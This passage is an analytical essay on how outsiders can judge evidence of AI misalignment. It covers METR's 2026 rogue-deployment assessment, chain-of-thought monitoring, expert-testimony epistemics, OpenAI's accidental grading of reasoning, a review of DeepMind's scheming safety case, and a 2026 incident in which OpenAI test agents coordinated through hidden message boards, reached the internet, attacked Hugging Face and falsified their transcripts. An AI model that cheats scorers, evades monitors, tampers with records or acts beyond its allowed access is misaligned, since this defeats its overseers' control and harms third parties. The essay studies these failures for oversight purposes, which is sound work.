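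Behaviour in real use has less of this weakness, so accounts like Greenblatt's are more valuable than their informality suggests. But a model may still behave differently when there are signs that someone will check its work.

### What METR could establish at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on more non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their unedited chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

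METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one very robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that actively investigated, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected these limits to weaken substantially within months as the agents became more capable.

The evidence on motive came largely from agents' behavior. METR drew its 44 incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own difficult tasks. In one incident, according to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then inserted code to erase the evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that agents routinely tried to cheat on its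 hardest tasks, "often in flagrant and elaborate ways". But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

METR's main reassurance came from the agents' limited abilities, so it did not have to decide whether any of the models had a hidden long-term aim. It gave little weight to standard tests of a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. METR found that agents are bad at stealth and at anticipating an opponent, which means they will struggle to maintain a large secret operation whatever they want. This way of bounding the risk differs from the one at issue in the objection, but it still required access, since nobody outside the companies could test their internal models or learn how closely the models were being watched. The reassurance is temporary, because once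 agents are capable enough, the risk will depend on what they are trying to do, and METR had no method for ruling out a well-hidden aim.

Investigators also learn less about causes from behaviour alone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to find out whether particular reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the first question requires training records, and answering the second requires the ability to run the model again. An outsider can know that an agent cheated without knowing whether the cause was one badly designed task or something that affects everything the model does.

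The four companies kept some control over what METR could publish. Each could remove confidential details, and any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its information, but they could not veto the whole report. METR mentioned removals only if it thought they mattered a good deal to its conclusions. It also acknowledges sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

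METR has not always had this much access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but asked for only minor changes, and the three reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, reviewers who can read only a company's account of its model can check the company's reasoning but have no independent way to find what the company missed.

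### How far to rely on written reasoning

METR's confidence depended heavily on the chain of thought. If a model has to write down its reasoning to do something difficult, anyone who reads it has a good chance of noticing a harmful plan before the model carries it out.

METR found that this was broadly the case in February and March 2026. The companies gave it information about how they had built their models, which METR used to conclude that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning could be. The companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce text that reads well without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

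The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned this in private notes. If the monitors had covered those notes, as they could cover a model's chain of thought, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR therefore thinks it would have been very hard for the models of that time to fool the monitors.

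The medical study suggests a limit to this protection. A model doesn't need a long plan to choose the wrong dose on a multiple-choice question, so it can be biased without writing the bias down. Secretly escaping a company's control would take a great deal of planning, which the models METR examined would have had to do in words. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about the elaborate schemes in takeover scenarios than about small distortions, though these could also add up to serious harm.

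METR's finding also depends on how developers built their models in early 2026. A company could adopt a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning in activations, or train the model until its written reasoning looks harmless. Either way, the written reasoning might read much as before, and outsiders would not know that it had become worse evidence unless the company told them or gave someone access to check.

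## Whether outsiders can judge what experts report

Suppose a researcher with full access to a model finds signs of a hidden aim and tells the company's directors, a regulator and the press. None of them can repeat the work, so they have to decide how much to trust the researcher's report. They have the same problem when a company announces that its model is safe.

### Evidence that only specialists can read

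In Redwood Research's April 2025 essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that evidence from a model's internals alone will rarely persuade people to do anything burdensome. He imagines researchers training an addition to a model to answer honestly about what will happen. It predicts that an action the model has proposed would have very bad consequences, probably not by accident, but nobody can understand how the action would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would provoke a strong response, however well theory and experiments supported the method. He has the same doubt about a deception probe that fires more often when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He concludes that the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand, and that even this may not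 be enough.

According to the objection, the decisive evidence is inside the model. If Greenblatt is right, that evidence is also the least likely to persuade people who can't interpret it, so giving specialists more access would not be enough to get a dangerous model withdrawn.

Greenblatt still sees several uses for such evidence. It can lead researchers to a prompt that makes the model do something plainly terrible, which they can then show to others, though someone who searches hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. It can support one explanation of a suspicious act over another, such as that a model sabotaged an experiment on purpose. Researchers can also use a good detector to test ways of removing misalignment, and staff can watch the model more closely if they believe the detector, without anyone else's agreement. Finally, a company could commit in advance to act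 on a particular result. He suggests a binding contract, which would work as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. The directors would then have to judge the method before they knew its result, when they had less reason to look for faults in it.

Several readers of Greenblatt's essay thought he was too pessimistic. One pointed out that doctors sometimes treat patients without symptoms on the basis of electrical activity in the brain, because such patterns have proved to be early warnings. If a probe's readings had often coincided with visible misbehaviour, people might learn to act on the readings alone. Greenblatt told another reader that this might not be much more convincing unless it happened many times, with misalignment that arose in models in real use. The statistics support his caution, since a probe that gives a false alarm 14% of the time still has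 about a 5% chance of being right 20 times in a row.

Another reader doubted that shocking behaviour has much effect either, and guessed that little had changed after the news that Google's Gemini had told a user to kill himself. Someone else replied that policy people in Europe cite this incident when they argue for holding developers accountable. The incident is easy to understand, but it is weak evidence of the kind of misalignment that could lead to a takeover, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would have strong reason to avoid such an outburst. Decision-makers who respond only to what they can understand may therefore respond to incidents that reveal little about the risk of takeover.

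A third complaint was that Greenblatt hadn't tested his claim against history. Governments banned the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though voters couldn't see the damage and the evidence came from instruments and atmospheric chemistry. People sometimes act on readings they can't interpret if they have good reasons to trust the people who can.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably believe one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. A layperson could use all five to assess a company's claim that its new model is safe.

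Many statements in a technical argument, such as "Our probes found no sign of deception," are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice when one side of a debate answers every point and the other never does. This is some evidence of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that smooth answers may only show good coaching. Judging a debate this way works less well when one side controls access to the evidence. If a critic asks about a model's training and the company declines to answer for commercial reasons, the critic may have nothing more to say, and the company can appear to have won.

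Agreement from other experts is useful only if it is partly independent. Let H be the claim that a model is safe, X the company's statement that it is, and Y the same statement from a second expert. Goldman shows that the two statements together should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

If the second expert is just as likely to follow the company when the company is wrong as when it is right, the second fraction is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the expert follows the company only 40% of the time.

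Suppose a company would call its model safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it weren't. A reader who is 80% confident that the model is safe should become about 86% confident when the company says it is. If a consultant who has only read the company's summary, and tends to accept it, agrees, the reader should stay at about 86%. If a reviewer who has run separate tests agrees, and would do so 90% of the time if the company were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong, the reader's confidence should rise to about 95%. The number of people who endorse a model therefore matters less than how many of them could have found out that the company was mistaken.

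To judge an expert's competence, Goldman relies on credentials and other experts' assessments. In an established profession, a novice can tell from a licence that someone competent has checked the practitioner. AI safety gives novices less to rely on. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's first report on the risk that a model would sabotage its work, Bowman (2025) says the company avoided the term "safety case" because other fields use it for rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics. Anthropic spent about six months on the 60-page report, which covered Claude Opus 4. Most of the recent work was finding out from hundreds of people what would happen if the model misbehaved, including who would see it and how fast they would respond.

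Two groups then reviewed the report. One was a separate team at Anthropic with access to all the same information. The other was METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, read an unredacted version and could put questions to many parts of the company. Both disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. METR's agreement is stronger evidence for an outsider than the internal team's, because METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic for their jobs. But METR's view was only partly independent, because Anthropic supplied the documents and answered the questions. Bowman says the outside review was "tricky to set up" and that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for.

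Interests are often the easiest of the five for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Some of this gap could come from companies choosing to study more promising drugs, but readers still have reason to discount the companies' good news. The same discount applies to good news from AI companies, since they sell the models they assess, but not to their bad news. When a company admits to a training mistake that nobody outside could have discovered, the admission is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

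Outsiders find it harder to judge experts when all of them have an interest at stake. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. Critics of AI companies also have careers and donors that could bias them. In *Living with Ignorance*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero thinks it may be usual for all the experts to have such interests, with novices often unable to tell which ones are biased.

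Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence outsiders have for judging experts. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that others don't. The method only works for questions whose answers eventually become plain to everyone. Many claims about AI meet that condition, such as that a company has fixed a weakness or that a model will soon be able to do a certain task. The claim that a model has no hidden aim may not, because if it is true, that may never become plain, and if it is false, people may find out too late for the discovery to be useful.

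Outsiders can use a company's track record to judge how careful it is. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents in which Anthropic exposed its models' chains of thought (CoT) to the training signal by mistake. One technical error affected about 8% of the chains of thought, went unnoticed for a long time and reached three models, including Opus 4.6, which had already been affected by an earlier error of the same kind. So even an honest assurance about how a company trains its models may be wrong, because the company may not know about its own mistakes.

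Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more sceptical and denies that a novice in doubt can reliably reach a better justified judgement by assessing the experts.

### Having the ability and using it

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that anyone with a high school education and a web browser can judge whether scientists are expert, honest and willing to answer criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. For example, if a palaeontologist describes a series of transitional fossils leading to modern whales and someone keeps repeating that there are no transitional fossils, a listener who knows no palaeontology can still notice that this person has failed to respond.

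Anderson tried her method on climate change, mostly by following links from Wikipedia. She quickly found surveys in which about 97% of actively publishing climate scientists accepted that human activity was warming the planet. She also found that scientists who weren't convinced had published about half as many papers as those who were.

Anderson's tests are harder to use on an AI company's claims. She counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data without good reason or avoid peer review. But a company may withhold data to protect people's private conversations or to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell which from the refusal. She also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus. A voter can do this about the age of a fossil without harm. But if officials suspend judgement about a model, the company will usually release it, so officials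 have to act on some probability before the experts agree.

Anderson admits that many people don't use the abilities she describes. The share of Americans who believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010, although scientists were becoming more certain. She attributes such gaps to misleading news reports, to people mixing mainly with others who share their politics, and to a tendency to judge experts by whether their conclusions are welcome. In an experiment she cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs of supposed climate scientists, along with their strong academic credentials. When the scientist described global warming as a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the scientist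 described the risk as low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

Kahan's subjects could see that the scientists were well qualified, and many still rejected the ones they disagreed with. A better display of credentials would probably not have helped much, which matters for the proposed tools that show how reliable public figures are. AI takeover might be easier to discuss than climate change as long as views about it don't line up with party politics, though they could.

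### Why informed people still disagree

Some disagreements persist even when people try hard to understand each other. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes some of them as specialists and others as generalists who forecast on many subjects. The institute had already found large differences between specialists and generalists in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

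The participants' views did not change dramatically, despite a great deal of new information and contrary argument. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that differences in access to information did not cause their disagreement. They disagreed partly about timing, since 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

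Bayes' rule shows how the same audit can persuade a worried researcher and barely move a sceptical official, even if both reason well and trust the auditors. In the worked example, the auditors are 14 times as likely to flag a misaligned model as an aligned one. A flag should therefore raise the probability of misalignment from 20% to 78% for the researcher, but from 0.1% to only about 1.4% for the official. They may then be further from agreeing on what to do than they were before the audit. To bring the official up to 50%, the evidence would have to favour misalignment by a factor of about 1,000.

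You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that both groups had greatly underestimated near-term AI progress. The skilled generalists had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI benchmark results that later occurred. Goldman recommends judging experts by this sort of track record, and this one is a reason to give less weight to anyone who dismissed AI risk because they expected slow progress. But it doesn't show how likely a capable model is to be misaligned, and there are no comparable results on that question yet. The 2023 project was also small and concerned AI in general, so it doesn't show how people would respond to strong evidence about one particular model.

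### Graders that could see the reasoning

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a fault in how it had trained some recent models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and another language model, called a grader, may score each attempt. OpenAI found that some graders had been able to read the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as well as its answer, which can teach a model to leave alarming thoughts out of that reasoning.

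Nobody outside OpenAI could have known this, and OpenAI found out only after it built a system to search its past training runs for the error. The company investigated, concluded that substantial damage was unlikely, and showed Redwood Research a draft of its account before publishing it.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines two main pieces of evidence from OpenAI. OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the scores given by graders that could see the reasoning and those given by graders that couldn't. It also tracked a measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals to someone monitoring them, which stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training without the fault for GPT-5.4 Instant and got a similar result, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

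The reviewer could check whether these results supported OpenAI's conclusion, and mostly thought they did. The results removed about 80% of the extra worry that the news of the fault would otherwise have caused. But the reviewer also described how the results could all be correct and the damage still serious. The affected grader was used in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those and got a lower score each time, that would be 15 attempts in every million, too few to show up in the comparison of graders. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model might gradually learn to leave out this subject while its reasoning about everything else stayed the same, so the measure of monitoring would not change either. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of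 power-seeking goals or similar things. OpenAI's staff said they thought it was unlikely that such mentions had received lower scores, but they could not share their reasons.

Whether such a faint pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. OpenAI keeps the amount secret for commercial reasons, and the reviewer calls it the most important fact missing from the account. The reviewer guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The reviewer also guessed that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of scores. On these guesses, the model could have learned the unwanted lesson from up to 1% of 1.5% of ten trillion tokens, or 1.5 billion. That may be more training than in almost any published experiment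 on how quickly a model learns to hide its reasoning. OpenAI had run its own experiments, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. But those experiments tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a habit of rarely mentioning bad goals might change at a different speed.

The reviewer's verdict depends on what one assumes about the missing facts. OpenAI's account looks very reasonable if they are all favourable, and a bit weaker if the reader ignores claims that OpenAI made without evidence. If OpenAI might have chosen what to report in order to reassure people, the reviewer finds the account "absolutely not convincing".

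The assumption matters a lot, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose that before OpenAI published anything, the chance of serious damage was 10%, and that if there was no damage, OpenAI would publish reassuring results 90% of the time.

| Assumption about OpenAI | Chance of reassuring results if there was damage | Remaining chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts are favourable | 5% | 0.6% |
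| Unsupported claims ignored | 20% | 2.4% |
| Results selected to reassure | 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the reader has learned nothing, however good the experiments look. An outsider with no technical training can understand this and ask what would make selective reporting difficult. For example, OpenAI could publish its tests in advance or let a reviewer see the confidential figures.

Redwood Research's outside review improved the public evidence. The first draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this accident. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the writing of earlier ones, which may pass on bad habits, and rewarding good answers can itself change how a model reasons. Either could matter more than the accident, so a campaigner who knew only about the accident might press OpenAI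 to fix the smaller problem. Redwood has its own stake, since it hopes to do more such reviews, and its access depended on OpenAI's invitation.

### Faults in a published argument

The second review had much less help from the developer. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined it as safety engineers would examine the case for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

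The argument has a simple form. Write H for severe harm from scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness:

1. H requires both S and A.
2. The model lacks S or lacks A.
3. So the model cannot cause H.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google DeepMind supported the second premise with tests of the model. Barrett and colleagues could read about these tests but could not extend them to the system in use. They could, however, challenge the first premise using public knowledge. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Threat modelling and examples were supposed to support this claim, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting it.

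They also found apparent counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a mistake in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. Both incidents required only privileged access and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth.

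These examples are less decisive than Barrett and colleagues suggest. Both were accidents, and the Knight Capital loss falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Google DeepMind might reply that it meant something much worse than either, but it never defined severe harm in its safety case, one of the faults Barrett and colleagues found. It also did not specify whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" covered a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide about releasing the model.

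They judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on those particular tasks. They thought the results only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use, partly because nothing ruled out the possibility that it had deliberately underperformed.

This is good evidence that outsiders can judge a lot without inside access. Anyone who reads carefully can notice a missing definition, and the CrowdStrike failure was in the news. But these outsiders had experience in safety engineering or machine learning, and the work took about four person-months. They also showed only that the argument did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe. The model might still have been safe, and to find out they would have needed, among other things, descriptions of the full system and its oversight, the company's hazard analysis, and its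 response to the concern about underperformance. Finding gaps in an argument is therefore most useful where the developer has the burden of proof.

### AI advisers

AI tools could make this kind of scrutiny easier. A tool could read every safety case as it appears and list undefined terms, claims without evidence and conclusions that go beyond the tests. It could compare a company's assurances with what happened later, or trace ten reassuring articles back to one press release, so that readers don't mistake them for independent sources. People could check most of these findings by following the tool's references.

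An AI tool is hard to trust when people use it to judge things they can't check, such as whether a million pages of training logs contain signs of a hidden aim. The tool may itself be misaligned, so people need to know that it would not mislead them, which is the same kind of fact they wanted it to establish. This is a practical worry because the most capable tools are likely to come from the companies whose models are in question. METR attached a caveat of this sort to its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which it used an OpenAI model to analyse the logs.

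The circle is tighter in some cases than in others. Suppose again that 20% of models are misaligned, and that an honest tool finds evidence in the logs of 70% of the misaligned ones. People check whatever it finds, so false alarms do no harm. The chance that a model is misaligned when the tool finds nothing is then as follows:

| The tool | Chance that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 7% |
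| Has a 20% chance of hiding evidence, unrelated to the model's faults | 10% |
| A copy of the model, which hides evidence whenever it is misaligned | 20% |

A tool that may be dishonest is still quite useful for examining a model if the tool's faults are unrelated to the model's. A copy of the suspect model can't help clear it, because if the copy reports no problem, the probability that the model has one doesn't change.

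One approach is to ask a tool only for findings that people can confirm. A damning passage in the logs may take a year to find but only a minute to read. This works well for accusations, but when a tool reports that the logs contain nothing suspicious, there is no passage to check. Researchers have proposed having two AI systems debate, so that each has a reason to expose what the other conceals. Greenblatt thinks debate could extend what people can understand, but that some harmful actions may be too subtle or complex for even a good debate to explain. Two debaters with the same hidden aim might also agree not to mention it.

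Another approach is to let tools build up a track record. A forecasting tool that has been right about thousands of events deserves some trust on the next one, but less on questions that nobody will ever settle, where a misaligned tool could mislead people without hurting its record. Testers could make deception riskier for the tool by mixing in logs from models in which they had planted an aim. If a tool hid evidence in 10% of cases and could not tell the planted cases from the rest, 50 such tests would have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once. If it could tell them apart, the tests might never catch it, a problem evaluators already have with the models themselves.

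People could also consult several tools from different companies. If each of three tools had a 20% chance of hiding evidence and their faults were independent, the chance that all three would hide it is 0.8%. If the faults had a common cause, the chance could be as high as 20%. Developers often use similar data and methods, and some train new models on the output of old ones, so the true figure is probably in between. Goldman's formula applies to machines as it does to people, and using it requires some idea of how the tools came to agree.

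A weaker model is a safer assistant in one respect, because it is less able to plan a deception. METR's reassurance about the agents of early 2026 rested on similar limits in their abilities. But a weaker model may also miss what a stronger one has hidden, and the gap will matter more as the strongest models improve. Publishing an assistant's weights, training data and records of its work would let many specialists look for faults. That would solve the problem of access to the assistant, but the specialists would still have too few methods for recognising a hidden aim.

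None of these measures completely removes the circularity, but a regulator could combine them. It could use AI tools freely to search for problems, since its staff would check each one the tools reported. It should be much more reluctant to approve a model's release on the grounds that the tools found nothing, particularly if the same company built the model and the tools.

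## The incidents of 2026, followed from first sign to response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the attack, so people can see which steps between evidence and action failed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own with software tools. It received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But an estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

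### Warnings before the attack

The first signs came two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a software store that many agents shared, asking others to upload the file. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access around that time.

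On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, which were using the store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the store and it went down. OpenAI then found signs that they had gained administrator-level control of it. The company took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

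People with access had seen evidence of misbehaviour on three occasions. They understood some of it, since they repaired the security flaws, but they did not recognise what the agents' messages to each other meant or get that information to the people inside the company who could have stopped the tests.

Better tools for reading activations would probably have made little difference, because the agents wrote their messages in abbreviated English. OpenAI had not used the automated reviewer from its commercial products during the tests. After the attack, the company ran it on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions.

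OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the test in June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents found new weaknesses in July, but it could have affected how the main model developed. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that model's training to June 11, when the earlier agents' messages were still in the store. The model may have learned in training that looking for such messages was useful.

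### What Hugging Face could see

The agents found a new way to exchange messages on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate serious warnings from routine activity. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement.

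Hugging Face had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours a job that it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The case shows that AI can help people understand an incident, and that safeguards meant to prevent misuse can get in the way.

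Hugging Face could tell from its records that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose agents they were. It suggested that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. An obedient model working for a criminal could have left the same records as a misaligned model acting against its developer's wishes. Hugging Face could respond to the attack without knowing which kind it faced, but it could not have told the public that a developer had lost control of its agents.

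OpenAI didn't know this either. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's timeline puts this contact a day earlier.) On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems, where agents had been extending their control. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them, and had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

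OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21, ten days after the attack began and eight weeks after its staff first noticed the message board. At that point, neither company could have worked out everything that had happened from its own records, and they made the connection only because they compared evidence.

The attack had largely ended by then, though not mainly because of either company's response. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The outside investigators think some unrelated process probably shut them down. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

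### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI's first announcement left a lot unexplained. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it the day before. OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete.

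On July 29, it also agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms along with their findings. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
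- What instructions did they have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The investigation formally covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records were from July 7 or later. The day before the agreement, METR had published a proposal for such investigations, in which it wanted them to cover the excluded questions about the agents' behaviour.

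The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it meant outsiders couldn't test what else the model would do.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the investigation's general scope and terms. It also limited quotations from the agents' chains of thought to 30 passages, although the private version contained more than 100. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, to analyse the records.

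They needed those models because they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, or roughly 72 for each investigator per day. Many ran to millions of tokens, and a person reading at normal speed would need around 50 hours for each million. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and spot-checked what it found.

But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had made up the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. As an analyst, the model made mistakes that took the investigators some time to notice, and it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. So even with unusual access, the outside investigators relied partly on the honesty of a model they were investigating.

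Hugging Face avoided some of this risk by using an unrelated model, but its records covered only its side of the attack. Rereading a sample of OpenAI's transcripts with a second model would have been a useful check.

### What the records revealed

OpenAI and the outside investigators each published a report on August 26. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the reports' lengths as 37 and 91 pages. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had found the message board used in the attack, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Some agents took charge and assigned jobs to hundreds of others.

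At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records in which an agent appeared to have run one command when it had actually run another. The investigators saw only small, obvious tests of this technique, but could not rule out subtler uses. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people.

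Cotra has since described five things that she had wrong before the investigation:

- She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that one agent had created. She found hundreds of separate agents working together.
- She had thought that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be exaggerated or confused. The agents had used several message boards, including places on the open internet.
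- She had believed that they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Most wanted to learn how the scorer worked.
- She had not anticipated that agents would risk failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group.
- She had not expected them to make such an effort to manipulate their own records.

The third mistake was understandable, because OpenAI had said in its July announcement that the agents were after test solutions. But the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They were looking for a way to deceive the scorer in case it read their transcripts and disqualified them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

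Someone who reasoned perfectly from the July announcement would still have had little chance of discovering this, because the announcement gave the wrong motive and the evidence against it was in transcripts that only OpenAI could release. The size of the attack was also hard to judge from outside. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible.

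The investigation depended on time as well as access. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received nearly 1,200, selected by a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Cotra says they discovered the extent of the tampering on the second-to-last day. If they had stayed only two days, the public report might have left out one of its most worrying findings.

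Some of what Cotra learned would have become public anyway, because OpenAI revealed several key details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, a week after the investigation began. But the talk also relied on OpenAI's private records and its decision to share them.

### Readable evidence and missing causes

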